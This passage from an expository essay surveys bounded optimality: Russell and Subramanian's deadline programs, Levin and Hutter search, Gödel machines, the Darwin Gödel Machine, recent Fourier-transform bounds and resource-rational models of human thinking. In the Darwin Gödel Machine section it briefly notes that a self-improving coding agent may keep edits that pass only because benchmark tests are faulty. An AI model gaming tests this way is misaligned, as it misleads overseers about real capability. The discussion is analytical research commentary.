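Running rule 2 and then rule 3 ties for best on both the original machine and the faster one. But at half speed, a program scores nothing unless it starts with rule 1, and no program is best at all three speeds.

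There are so many ties because each rule's quality is exactly a tenth of its run time in seconds. Putting rule 1 before rule 2 earns 0.2 during the five seconds that rule 2 needs but delays rule 2's 0.5 by two seconds, so the gain and the loss cancel out.

### The mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian also simulated a machine that sorts letters. A camera scans the postcode, a program reads it, and the letter goes into a bin. The program has until the next letter arrives. It scores 1 for a correct bin, 0 for a wrong bin, and a fixed score for sending the letter to a reject bin. A real sorter from the early 1990s used a single neural network on a chip. Russell and Subramanian wanted to know whether a sequence of networks could do better on the same hardware.

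They gave the program 40 candidate networks, with run times from 1 to 40 seconds, and assumed that a network running for t seconds reads a postcode correctly with probability 1 − e^(−0.9t), which is about 59% for one second and 99% for five.

Running a worse network after a better one never helps, so only lists in rising order of quality matter. There are still 2^40 of these, about a trillion. The algorithm avoids checking them all by filling in a table. Each entry records the best score of any list that ends with a given network at a given time. To fill in an entry, the algorithm tries each weaker network as the previous one and adds the improvement in quality multiplied by the probability that the deadline hasn't yet arrived. With n networks and a combined run time of L, this takes on the order of n²L steps, which is about 1.3 million here.

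The best sequence and the best single network both did best at about six letters a minute, where the sequence was about 7% better. The improvement came from software alone. Because the sequence starts with a quick network, it usually has an answer ready if the next letter comes early, so fewer letters go to the reject bin. When the intervals between letters varied more, with the average fixed at 20 seconds, the sequence's performance hardly changed and its lead over the best single network grew.

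Rules of thumb were less reliable. Choosing the network that would finish in time for 90% of letters worked badly when letters came every three seconds or faster, though it matched the best single network at slower rates. Choosing the one that would finish in time for half of the letters worked at the fastest rates but did much worse than the best single network at slow ones.

The 7% figure depends on the assumed accuracy curve and comes from comparing programs within a small family. A real chip could stop early when the first network's confidence is high, or pass the first network's partial results to the second. The simplified machine can do neither, and Russell and Subramanian leave the case where one process uses another's results to later work. So their sequence is provably the best list of these networks, but there may be better programs for the chip.

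### Asymptotic bounded optimality

Russell and Subramanian thought the strict definition might be too demanding to yield many general results. Computer scientists have the same difficulty with ordinary algorithms and deal with it by ignoring constant factors. A sorting method that takes about n log n steps for n items counts as an improvement on one that takes n², but making every step twice as fast does not.

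The corresponding idea for agents is asymptotic bounded optimality. A program l has this property in the worst case if there are constants k and n₀ such that, for every rival program l′ and every n greater than n₀,

V*(l, kM, n, E) ≥ V*(l′, M, n, E)

Here n measures how complex an environment is, V* is the program's lowest score across all environments of complexity n, and kM is the machine M made k times faster or given k times the memory. In other words, the program would match every rival if its own machine were better by some constant factor. An average-case version compares expected scores and drops n.

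The weaker property distinguishes a program that is only a little slow from one that needs a different design. The best score on the original machine is 0.25. Rule 3 alone reaches that score if its machine is about 9% faster, so it is asymptotically bounded optimal in the average-case sense. Rule 1 alone never reaches it, because its answer is worth only 0.2 however quickly it arrives.

The definition sets no limit on the constant k, so even the calculatively rational chess program, which is 10^50 times too slow, would satisfy the average-case version. Russell and Subramanian say they would be happy with an asymptotically optimal program unless k were enormous. The worst-case version is stricter, because a single k has to work for environments of every size above n₀. If the task is sorting and only speed counts, a method that takes n² steps eventually falls behind one that takes n log n,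 however large k is.

### One program for every deadline

An asymptotically bounded optimal program may suit only one kind of time pressure. Russell and Subramanian therefore looked for universal programs, which remain asymptotically bounded optimal no matter how the value of an action depends on time, as long as the ranking of the actions stays the same.

The construction uses a method that Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein published in 1991. The resulting program runs the best program for a deadline of one second, then the best program for two seconds, then for four, eight and so on. When the signal comes, it uses the best answer so far. With the three rules, the one-second program does nothing, because no rule finishes in one second. The programs for two, four and eight seconds use rule 1, rule 1 again, and rule 3.

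On a machine four times as fast, the universal program has rule 1's answer after 0.5 seconds and rule 3's answer after 2.75 seconds. One of the best programs for a random deadline on the original machine runs rule 1 and then rule 2. It has an answer worth 0.2 after 2 seconds and one worth 0.5 after 7. The universal program's answer on the faster machine is at least as good at every moment, so it scores at least as well wherever the deadline falls.

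The factor of four comes from the wasted runs. Suppose the runs last 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds. The 8-second run ends at 15 seconds and the 16-second run at 31. If the deadline falls just before 31 seconds, the best answer comes from the 8-second run, which used only a little more than a quarter of the time. No schedule can guarantee a ratio below four, and under mild assumptions only doubling schedules achieve four, according to *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025).

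An agent with a single prediction of the deadline can reduce the waste by shifting its schedule so that one run ends exactly at the predicted moment. That run takes as long as all the earlier runs together, so the answer comes from a run that used half the total time, and the ratio is two. But if the deadline comes a moment early, the last run is unfinished and the ratio is back near four. *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues, 2024) proves that every schedule that reaches two in this way and still guarantees four in the worst case is equally fragile.

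They also consider an agent that knows the probability distribution of the deadline. It can reduce the ratio of the average deadline to the average length of the longest finished run to about 2.77, again keeping the guarantee of four. For some distributions, no schedule with that guarantee does better. If the agent has a short list of possible deadlines instead, the best ratio depends on the length of the list, and is about 2.83 for two deadlines.

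A universal program still needs a rule for when to stop. If there is a signal at the deadline, it can stop then. If the result loses value with each second and there is no signal, the best time to stop depends on the rate of loss, which the program isn't given. Russell and Subramanian solve this by giving the program an aspiration level, like the one Simon's house seller uses, which the designer has to work out from how value depends on time. They don't cover uncertain deadlines that come without a signal, as when a scientist keeps improving a paper and risks another group publishing first.

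### Who finds the program

Every finite machine has at least one bounded optimal program, and the other programs can be ranked too, because each has a score. But the definition doesn't provide a way to find the best program or to tell how far a given program falls short of it.

Finding the best program can be hard even on the machine that only runs lists of rules. The table method is fast enough for 40 networks, but its running time grows with the combined run time of the rules. John Binder showed that an algorithm that can only look up the deadline distribution one value at a time needs exponentially many look-ups in the worst case. Trying every program for the chess computer is infeasible.

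The regress therefore returns in a milder form. A designer also has limited time and must decide how long to search for a better program, but the finished agent's score doesn't include the time spent searching. This omission can reasonably be defended because the designer searches only once and the program may then run for years. For a post office, 1.3 million steps of calculation are worthwhile if they help sort every later letter a little better. The defence is weaker for an agent that constantly meets new kinds of problem, or that has no designer to rely on.

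Russell has suggested that researchers first solve the problem completely for very restricted machines and environments, then move on to harder cases. The 1995 paper also covers the case where the designer learns the rules from examples, rather than having them in advance, and estimates their quality from the same experience. If each learned rule is within 0.02 of the best rule with the same run time, and each estimate of quality is within 0.01, the resulting program is within 0.04 of the best one. For some languages of rules, the number of examples needed grows only moderately as the required errors shrink.

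This result compares the learned rules with the best rules that the machine can express, so unlike AIXI's guarantees, it doesn't assume that the learner's hypotheses include the truth. That suits an agent much smaller than its world. The result does assume that new situations keep coming from the same distribution, and Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that an agent that learns may change the situations it meets later. The learning also happens outside the agent. They expect that a small program that has to do its own learning may never settle into a stable best form, and will have to keep rewriting itself as it becomes obsolete.

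By 2017 Russell was putting more weight on metareasoning. He proposed that an agent should estimate how much each possible computation would improve its decision, and do the most valuable one first. A chess player, for example, doesn't work out how to win after an absurd reply, because the opponent is unlikely to make it. Russell said this method gave very good results in searching game trees, without anyone designing a search algorithm for the purpose. He hoped that one such process could replace the separate algorithms that engineers write for two-player games, three-player games and games with dice.

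This may well be a good way to find strong programs, but it doesn't show that they are bounded optimal. The estimates take time and can be wrong. The 1995 paper had already said there is no reason to suppose that the approximations used in such methods are optimal in any sense.

### The choice of machine and tasks

Bounded optimality depends on the machine, much as the Legg-Hutter score depends on a reference machine. But the machine in Definition 6 is the one the agent runs on, so nobody has to pick it by convention, and an engineer can measure its speed and memory.

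The best design may still be sensitive to those measurements, as the three rules show. Russell and Subramanian speculate, without proof, that asymptotically optimal designs will be fairly stable if the machine is neither very small nor very powerful. A slight change in speed can alter which design is best on a very small machine, while an agent on a very powerful one can compute the ideal decision.

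The distribution of tasks is harder to justify. A post office can count how often letters arrive, but an agent that is supposed to handle anything that comes up has no similar record. The choice of distribution matters as much as the choice of hardware. In the three-rule example, doubling the range of possible deadlines has the same effect on the scores as doubling the speed of the machine.

Every program is bounded optimal in some task environment, such as one where every history has the same utility. So we learn little from being told only that an agent is bounded optimal. Russell notes that many researchers now explain apparent human irrationality as the product of a program well suited to the brain's limits, and adds that one can show this "if you make enough assumptions". The explanation is informative only if there is independent evidence for the assumed limits and tasks.

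Bounded optimality can make different predictions from perfect rationality. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If two players with unlimited resources know that they will play exactly 100 rounds, each will defect in the last round, because the other can't retaliate afterward. That removes the reason to cooperate in round 99, and the same argument applies to each earlier round, back to the first. The game theorist Abraham Neyman found that limited memory changes this. If each player is a machine with a fixed number of internal states, and that number is less than exponential in the number of rounds, there is an equilibrium in which the players mostly cooperate. Russell and Subramanian regard this as essentially a result about bounded optimality, with a limit on memory instead of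 speed.

### The world outside the machine

In Definition 6, slow thinking delays the agent's actions, but the program still affects the environment only through those actions. Bounded optimality therefore has the same problem with the Heating Up game as the Legg-Hutter score. Two programs that output the code at the same moment get the same score, however much heat each produces.

A modeller could fix this by counting the processor's heat as one of the agent's actions. Each computing step would then release heat into the environment, so the programs would have different policies. The same method would account for the toy car's battery.

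Damage to the agent is harder to handle, because the definition fixes the machine M for the agent's whole life and takes the maximum over the programs that M can run. A robot that installs more memory or loses half its processor no longer has the same machine. To keep the definition, the modeller would have to describe in advance every machine the robot might become and treat them all as a single M. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, object that bounded optimality still concerns an agent interacting with an external world, and they propose a measure for agents whose environment computes them and can modify them.

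## Programs that search for better programs

An agent with no designer would have to search for the best program on its own machine, which would take time away from its other work. Some search methods keep the total running time, including the search, within fixed limits of the best program's running time, but those limits can be enormous.

### Levin search

Leonid Levin published a universal search method in 1973. It works on problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. Checking a proposed pair takes one multiplication, so the method can run arbitrary programs and test whatever they print.

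The search goes through phases. In phase i, it runs every program shorter than i bits, and a program of ℓ bits gets 2^(i−ℓ) steps, so each extra bit of length halves a program's time. If no program has printed a correct answer by the end of the phase, the next phase begins and every program gets twice as many steps as before.

If a program of ℓ bits finds the answer in t steps, including the check, Levin search takes roughly 2^ℓ · t steps (Hutter, 2002, *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*). For a 20-bit program that takes 1,000 steps, the search takes about a billion steps, or one second on a machine that performs a billion steps a second. Increasing the program's length to 60 bits, with t still at 1,000, raises the search time on the same machine to about 36,500 years.

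The factor 2^ℓ depends on the program but not on the size of the problem. Levin search is therefore as fast as any program for the task, up to a constant factor.

An even simpler schedule gives program 1 every second step, program 2 every second remaining step, and so on, in the order 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4. Program 10 gets one step in 1,024. Hutter pointed out that the search by phases is itself a program on this list, so the simple schedule is slower by at most a constant factor. He still recommended the search by phases because that constant is large.

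Levin search needs a quick way to check answers, which agents often lack. A robot can check that a route avoids the walls, but it can't quickly check that no other route is better. Hutter names learning from rewards as one of the problems that don't fit the method.

### Hutter's fastest algorithm

Hutter's own algorithm doesn't need answers that are easy to check. It needs an exact specification of the problem, and a slow program that solves the problem will do. It then looks for proofs that faster programs always give the same answers. Three processes share the machine:

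- One process gets 10% of the time and lists every possible proof in a formal system. Some proofs establish that a program p always agrees with the specification and takes at most t_p(x) steps on input x. The process adds each such program to a list, together with its time bound.
- Another process, also with 10%, calculates the time bounds for the input at hand and keeps track of the program with the lowest one.
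- The remaining 80% goes to running that program for 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on. At each restart, the process switches to whichever program has the lowest bound by then. It prints the first answer it gets, which must be correct because the program came with a proof.

Hutter proved that, for every program p with such a proof, the total time is at most

5 · t_p(x) + d_p · (time to calculate t_p(x)) + c_p

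where d_p and c_p do not depend on the input. Most of the factor of five comes from the doubling, which can waste up to three quarters of the running time, as it did in the schedules for an unknown deadline. The running process has only 80% of the machine, and four divided by 0.8 is five.

Only one program at a time gets most of the computing time, so the large factor 2^ℓ no longer multiplies the running time. But the algorithm must still search through exponentially many proofs, and c_p includes the steps needed to reach the right one. That number roughly doubles with every extra bit in the proof. For a proof of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of text, c_p is more than 10^300 steps. The formula implies that c_p becomes negligible for sufficiently long inputs, but no physical machine will ever finish processing an input that long. Hutter called the constants "tremendous" and presented the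 result partly as a warning about formulas that hide them.

Hutter's example was multiplying two n × n matrices. The schoolbook method takes about 2n³ operations, and Volker Strassen had found one that takes about n^2.81. If the specification is the schoolbook method, Hutter's algorithm takes at most five times as long as Strassen's, plus the constants. In 2002 nobody knew whether there was a method that took about n² log n operations. If there was one, with a proof, Hutter's algorithm would match it within a factor of five even before anyone discovered it, so one can write down a nearly fastest program without knowing how fast it is.

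The algorithm is also short, because it consists of the specification and a fixed amount of extra code. Longer programs that come with proofs therefore can't improve on the growth rate of its running time, which is why Hutter's title includes both "fastest" and "shortest".

### Functions with no fastest program

In 1967 Manuel Blum proved that some computable functions have no fastest program. According to one version of his speedup theorem, there is a function such that for every program that computes it, another program is exponentially faster. On all but finitely many inputs, the faster program takes at most t steps if the original takes 2^t. The same is true of the faster program, so the speedups never end. No general method can therefore find the fastest program for every function, since some functions have none, even if one ignores constant factors.

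Hutter's algorithm can also compute Blum's function, so another program computes it exponentially faster. This doesn't contradict Hutter's theorem, which covers only programs with a proof of correctness in the formal system. The system therefore contains no proof that the faster program computes Blum's function.

Blum's theorem doesn't refute bounded optimality on a fixed finite machine, either, because such a machine can hold only finitely many programs. As Hutter notes, the programs in Blum's endless series grow longer, so eventually they no longer fit in the machine's memory. Each speedup may also fail on finitely many inputs, which might include every input that the machine could store or would meet in its lifetime.

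The theorem does restrict asymptotic bounded optimality, which allows problems to grow without bound. If the task is to compute Blum's function as quickly as possible, then for every program, some other program is faster by more than any constant factor on large enough inputs, so no program is asymptotically bounded optimal in the worst-case sense.

### The Gödel machine

Hutter's algorithm never improves its own search. It spends 10% of its time listing proofs in a fixed order, even if another order would be much quicker. In *Gödel Machines* (2003), Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for proofs.

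A Gödel machine starts with a proof searcher and an ordinary program for its task. The searcher's axioms describe the hardware, all of the initial code and a utility function. While the ordinary program works, the searcher looks for a proof that a particular rewrite is useful, and the machine makes the rewrite as soon as the searcher finds a proof.

Before a Gödel machine switches to new code, it has to prove that switching now has higher expected utility than continuing to search, including any rewrites that the search may still lead to. Proving that the new code is better than the old isn't enough. Suppose the machine has 1,000 letters left to sort, and its present code sorts 80% of them correctly. The searcher finds code that sorts 90% correctly but leaves no room for a proof searcher. If the machine switches now, it will sort 900 letters correctly. But if it keeps the old code for 100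 more letters and then finds code that is 99% accurate, it will sort 971 correctly.

Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, a result *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* calls the Global Optimality Theorem. If the axioms are true, the machine can't accept a small improvement when it would do better to keep searching. Its calculation is also more complete than a designer's. Because the axioms describe the machine's own speed, a proof has to allow for the time further searching would take.

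But the theorem covers only the rewrites that the machine makes. If the searcher never finds a proof, the machine runs its initial program forever, and more slowly than it could without a searcher. The theorem doesn't guarantee that this program is any good. Schmidhuber argued that if no provably useful rewrite exists, humans won't find one either. That is true of humans who insist on a proof from the same axioms, but engineers often improve a chess program without a proof, by changing it and counting how many more games it wins.

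A rewrite is especially hard to justify if the new code will also rewrite itself based on proofs. Suppose both versions use the same axioms, T. To approve the new code, the machine has to prove that the new code's later rewrites will be useful. The new code will make a rewrite when it finds a proof in T that the rewrite is useful. So the machine has to prove, within T, that any rewrite T proves useful really is useful.

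Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system containing basic arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Martin Löb extended this result in 1955, showing that such a system can prove "if S is provable in this system, then S is true" only when it already proves S. The machine would therefore have to find the proof for each of its successor's rewrites in advance, which would leave little point in building a successor that searches better. AI theorists call this problem the Löbian obstacle.

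Stronger axioms help for a while. If the machine has T and an extra axiom that T's proofs are reliable, it can approve a successor that uses only T, but that successor has weaker axioms than the machine. A machine that starts with a hundred such axioms, each covering the system below it, can approve a hundred generations before it runs out. The same gap affects how the machine evaluates its present code, since the value of continuing to search also depends on rewrites it has not yet proved useful.

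### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Testing avoids the need for such proofs. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) describes a system that starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and the code that gives it instructions and tools. In each round, the system picks agents from an archive, and each agent edits its own code to produce a new version. The system tests the new versions on programming tasks and adds only those that still work to the archive. It keeps many versions because a mediocre one may lead to a much better one several edits later.

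The share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages.

The SWE-bench tasks came from a subset called SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI said in February 2026 that this benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. The Darwin Gödel Machine doesn't retrain its language model, so the first agent could also have used memorised solutions, and they probably don't explain the whole rise in scores. Faulty tests are a more serious problem for a system that selects its own successors by their scores, because it may keep edits that score well only because of the faults.

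Even a sound test can mislead a system that tries many versions. Suppose 100 versions each have a 50% chance of solving any given task, and the system tests each on 200 tasks. The highest score will typically be about 59%, although no version is better than any other. Testing on new tasks would reveal this, but it would add to the resources the search uses.

The regress about how long to think also arises in this system. Its agents can edit their own code, but they can't change how the system maintains the archive or picks parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) cites two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can also edit the procedure for making changes. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, covered in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), instead picks parents using a measure based on an agent's whole line of descendants. This approximates what the original Gödel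 machine has to prove, since an edit can be valuable because of the later edits it makes possible.

### The Fourier transform

Finding out whether a program is the best can take decades, even when the task is exactly defined and only speed counts. The discrete Fourier transform calculates how strongly each of n frequencies is present in n measurements of a signal, such as a sound. Each output is a weighted sum of all n inputs, so the obvious method takes about n² operations. In 1965 James Cooley and John Tukey published the fast Fourier transform, which reuses partial sums and takes about n log n operations. For a million measurements, that is about 20 million operations instead of a trillion.

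For sixty years nobody found a method with a lower rate of growth or proved that none existed. In 1973 Jacques Morgenstern proved that n log n operations are necessary, but only for methods that never multiply by a number larger than one in absolute value.

In October 2026 OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that beat n log n for both the Fourier transform and multiplying whole numbers. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, counted them among the highlights of a release that covered 372 mathematical problems. The new Fourier transform runs in time n(log n)^(1−ε), and Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, gives ε as 10^−13. If the old and new algorithms had the same constant factors, the new one would save about three operations in ten trillion on a million measurements.

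David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven published an n log n algorithm for integer multiplication in 2021. In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, Harvey (2026) recalls that experts widely believed this rate to be optimal. The proposed algorithm would improve on it by a factor of (log n)^ε. Although ε is tiny, Harvey regards the improvement as enormous, because this factor eventually exceeds all the savings researchers had made since 1971.

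Over the next few weeks, online contributors raised the saving for the Fourier transform. In early November Yao and Liu (2026), in *A Numerical Refinement of an Exact Discrete Fourier Transform Bound*, reached an ε of 0.0030201659, which would save just under 1% for a million measurements. This improved on the previous value by only 5.9 × 10^−9, and they calculated that the underlying construction could not raise ε much further. That limit applied only to this construction, although an observer who knew only the series of records might have concluded that the best possible value was just above 0.00302.

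On 24 November OpenAI proved that the exponent of the logarithm can come as close to 1/2 as desired, but not below it. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains that the result concerns the number of gates in a linear circuit, where each gate forms a weighted sum of two values that are already available. The circuit needs at least a constant times n√(log n) gates.

The proof that no circuit with fewer gates can compute the Fourier transform is the more surprising half of the result. The transform corresponds to an n × n matrix of weights. If a circuit with too few gates could compute it, a closely related matrix could be written as the sum of a low-rank matrix, whose rows are all combinations of a small number of rows, and a matrix with few nonzero entries. OpenAI proved that no such sum exists. For decades, researchers had been able to prove that an explicitly defined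 transformation of this kind needs more than a constant times n gates only for restricted circuits.

The same release settled Hutter's example. The number of operations needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows essentially as n^(9/4), so the n² log n method he had wondered about doesn't exist. If the formal system in Hutter's algorithm is strong enough to contain the necessary proofs, the algorithm had this rate of growth from the start, 24 years before anyone knew it.

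Finding proofs also takes much less computing than it used to. OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 problems in the October work and used about three hours of computing for each one it solved, according to Aaronson (2026). Hutter's algorithm would still give correct answers if such a model suggested the proofs, as long as a simple program checked each one. Hutter's guarantee would also hold, with larger constants, if half of the search time still went to working through the list of all proofs. So c_p is enormous because the guarantee has to hold in the worst case, and a good proof finder may need far less time on problems that people care about.

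Even matching upper and lower bounds don't identify the best program for a real computer. The linear-circuit model doesn't count preparing the weights or moving data through memory, and Maier notes that moving data takes most of the time in practice. For a million measurements, the new method could save at most a factor of four to five, ignoring constants that nobody has calculated. Maier expects hospital scanners and audio software to keep using the fast Fourier transform. It may even be the best program for some of those machines, but an engineer can't determine that from either bound.

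## Resource-rational analysis, human thinking as the test case

Psychologists have applied bounded optimality to people. Nobody wrote the brain's programs, but evolution and learning may have tuned them, and experimenters can measure what people do when thinking becomes more expensive. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define the best strategy for a single decision as

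h* = argmax_{h in H_B} ( E[u(result)] − E[cost(t_h, ρ, λ)] )

H_B is the set of strategies that the brain B can carry out. The first term is the expected utility of the judgement or choice that a strategy leads to. The second is the expected cost of running the strategy for a time t_h while it occupies mental resources ρ, such as working memory. λ is the value, per unit of time, of whatever else the person could have done with those resources.

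Suppose a shopper can compare phone contracts by price alone, which takes 2 minutes and saves her $10 on average, or by every feature, which takes 20 minutes and is worth $16. If her time is worth 20 cents a minute, comparing every feature is better, because it is worth $12 after subtracting the value of her time, while comparing only prices is worth $9.60. At 50 cents a minute, she should compare only prices, which is then worth $9 rather than $6.

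The formula resembles Good's type II rationality, and a shopper who tried to solve it before every purchase would face the same regress. Lieder and Griffiths don't expect her to solve it. In Stigler's theory of search, the decision-maker has to work out when to stop looking, whereas Lieder and Griffiths propose that evolution, childhood development and learning have already done most of the optimisation, so the shopper only has to follow a simple rule. As with bounded optimality, a good rule can still lead her to rush one decision and agonise over another.

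Lieder and Griffiths adapt Russell and Subramanian's definition by replacing the machine with a brain and scoring it over a whole lifetime. This definition has no separate penalty for thinking, because slow thinking already lowers the score by delaying action. If we score each decision separately, we subtract a penalty for how much thinking about it lowers the score of later decisions. A further version replaces the true environment with what experience and evolution have revealed about it, because people can't be adapted to facts that never affected them or their ancestors.

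### From a definition to a model

To apply the formula, a psychologist has to decide which strategies belong in H_B and what they cost. Lieder and Griffiths recommend a procedure with five steps:

1. Describe the problem that some mental ability solves, and the ideal solution.
2. Assume a set of algorithms that the mind might use to approximate the solution, a cost for the resources they need, and a value for greater accuracy.
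3. Find the algorithm in the set with the best trade-off between accuracy and cost.
4. Compare its predictions with what people do.
5. If the predictions fail, revise the problem or the assumed limits and start again. Stop when the assumptions are realistic enough.

A modeller may stop revising the model even if people still behave quite differently from its predictions, as long as she has made a reasonable attempt to base its assumptions about their limits on the available evidence. If she had to keep revising until the predictions fitted, she could never find that people fall short of the standard.

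### One sample or three

A group's answers often match an ideal reasoner's probabilities more closely than any one member's answers do. Noah Goodman and colleagues modelled how people learn to sort objects into two categories. Their ideal learner considered every logical rule that might separate the categories and weighted each rule by its probability given the examples. The share of participants who put a new object in a given category matched this learner's probabilities almost perfectly. But each participant's answers looked as if they came from only one or a few rules, with more probable rules picked more often.

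In *One and Done?*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) asked whether such behaviour could be a good use of time. In their model, a person facing two options imagines possible states of the world, and more probable states come to mind more often. Each imagined state, or sample, favours one option, and the person chooses the option that most samples favour.

Suppose one of two options has a 70% chance of being right, but the person doesn't know which one. A single sample favours that option 70% of the time, so someone who copies the sample is right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The majority of three samples favours that option 78.4% of the time, which raises the chance of being right to 61.4%. Even unlimited sampling can't raise it above 70%.

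Drawing more samples per decision also leaves time for fewer decisions. The table shows the average number of correct choices made in the time it takes to draw 1,000 samples, when each action takes as long as drawing 10 samples (quick) or 100 samples (slow).

| Samples per decision | Chance of being right | Correct choices, quick action | Correct choices, slow action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50.0 | 5.00 |
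| 1 | 58% | 52.7 | 5.74 |
| 3 | 61.4% | 47.2 | 5.96 |
| 7 | 65.0% | 38.2 | 6.07 |

One sample is best with the quick action, but with the slow action three samples are better than one, and seven are better still. The switch from one to three comes when acting takes about 34 times as long as taking a sample.

These figures assume that a wrong choice wastes time but has no other penalty. If it also loses a point, three samples are better than one even with the quick action. People usually don't know how reliable the better option is, so Vul and colleagues averaged over all probabilities from 50% to 100%. Most of the benefit still comes from the first sample, which raises the average accuracy from 50% to about 67%. Three samples raise it to 70%, and unlimited sampling to 75%. If a wrong choice loses as much as a correct one gains, one sample is best whenever the action takes less than about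 ten times as long as a sample.

The model predicts that people will take more mental samples when more is at stake. This fits studies cited by Lieder and Griffiths, in which people at first chose each option about as often as it paid off, then gradually moved towards always choosing the better one as the payments rose. These studies support the model only weakly, since almost any theory predicts that people try harder for more money. A sharper test would require knowing how long one sample takes, which the model doesn't specify.

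### Anchoring as economical adjustment

In a famous experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the number of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel. People then estimated how many there were, and their estimates were biased towards the number on the wheel. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from an initial value, the anchor, and adjust it too little.

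Stopping early may be sensible if each adjustment takes time. Lieder, Griffiths and Huys tested this in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (2018) by varying the penalties for time and error separately. Participants read about a commuter who had just reached a bus stop, and predicted when his bus would leave by clicking on a timeline. Participants had seen ten earlier departures, so the experimenters knew what information they had. Each prediction could earn up to 100 points. Depending on the round, participants lost 30 points for every second they took, 10 points for every unit of error, both or neither.

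In the first experiment, people started from their own guesses. The analysis included 24 of the 30 people recruited, because six had misunderstood the task. A second experiment, with 43 people in the analysis, supplied an anchor by first asking whether the commuter would leave before or after a particular time. The table shows how far the estimates moved from the anchor towards the actual departure time, as a share of the distance between the two.

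| What cost points | Own starting guess | Anchor supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Neither time nor errors | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| Errors only | 57.8% | 44.4% |
| Time only | 19.6% | 24.5% |
| Both | 42.5% | 32.0% |

In both experiments, people adjusted their estimates more when the penalty for errors was high and less when the penalty for taking time was high. The supplied anchors also affected predictions, which averaged 12.1 minutes after a high anchor and 10.0 minutes after a low one.

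The direction of these changes supports the theory better than their size does. When people lost points only for time, the best policy was to click anywhere immediately, yet they still moved their estimates about a fifth of the way toward the actual departure times. When they lost points only for errors, they could think for as long as they liked, but they moved their estimates little more than half the way. Part of this second gap comes from the measurement, because departure times were partly random and even a perfect predictor's estimates would not have moved all the way. The design also had only two levels of each penalty, and Lieder and colleagues acknowledge that people might be switching between a fast and a slow way of estimating rather than choosing the number of adjustments.

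Later experiments cast doubt on the adjustment process itself. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) formalized the idea and preregistered tests of it. If people stop adjusting too early, giving them less time should leave their estimates closer to the anchor. In four studies with 898 participants, they could not confirm this prediction. In two of the studies, which used a visual scale or a choice between two answers to allow faster responses, the anchoring effect vanished. They recommend discarding the present version of the model, though they still regard adjustment models as the most promising approach.

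The main rival explanation is selective accessibility, in which an anchor brings to mind facts consistent with it. *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring Effect* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports an eye-tracking study of people making estimates and concludes that both processes occur. If so, a model that explains the whole bias by the time adjusting takes has the wrong set of strategies in step 2, even if people do balance time against error sensibly.

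### Planning with visible thoughts

A theory of thinking is easier to test when each step of thought can be observed. In four experiments from 2022, participants planned a route for a spider through a web of 16 circles. Every circle hid a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points, and the route could pass through only three of them. Before moving, participants could click on circles to reveal the points, beginning near the spider and working outward. Each click took three seconds, so a participant had to decide which circle to reveal next and when to stop.

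The researchers treated these choices as a separate decision problem. Its states are what the participant knows so far, its actions are clicks, and its score is the expected value of the chosen route minus the cost of the clicks. Even this small web has more than four billion possible states of knowledge, but a computer can find the best policy for any given cost per click. That cost was the model's only adjustable number, apart from an allowance for random errors.

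On average, participants earned 0.92 points per round less than the best policy would have earned with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 points more than clicking at random. They explored whichever route looked best so far on 81.5% of their clicks, compared with 51.7% for random clicking and at least 74.6% for the best policy. The optimal model best described 45 of the 95 participants, and some version of a simpler rule that always explores the most promising route best described 41.

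The second experiment tested whether people explored the most promising route merely out of habit. The large gains and losses lay at the start of each route in one version, at the end in another, and anywhere in a third. The best policy is to check the first step of every route in the first version, follow single routes to the end in the second, and explore the most promising route in the third. People's clicks changed in the same way. This is much stronger evidence than the effect of higher payments, because the clicks of a person with one fixed way of planning would not have changed to match each version.

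In the third experiment, participants could click on any circle from the beginning. When the big rewards were at the end, most people started there and planned backward, as the optimal model predicted. But when large rewards could be anywhere, 92.4% of participants' clicks were on a circle next to one they had already revealed, compared with 75.5% for the optimal model. Adding a preference for planning forward made the model predict the clicks much better, but the researchers had found this preference in the data rather than deriving it from any known limit of the brain.

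However, the preference carried over to a different task in the fourth experiment, where participants planned a road trip and had to type a city's name to see its hotel price. The optimal model with a forward preference again predicted their searches best. Planning forward barely hurt participants' performance in these experiments, so the preference may be a habit that does little harm, or it may reflect a real limit that nobody has identified.

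Because the standard gives every strategy a score, psychologists can measure how far people fall short of it. Lieder and Griffiths report earlier work in which people's planning achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between the quality of decisions and the time spent, though it matched the optimal strategy on only about 55% of the steps. Since quite different strategies can evidently earn similar scores, a good score is poor evidence that a person is using the optimal strategy, which is why the record of clicks was so useful.

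### What a thought costs

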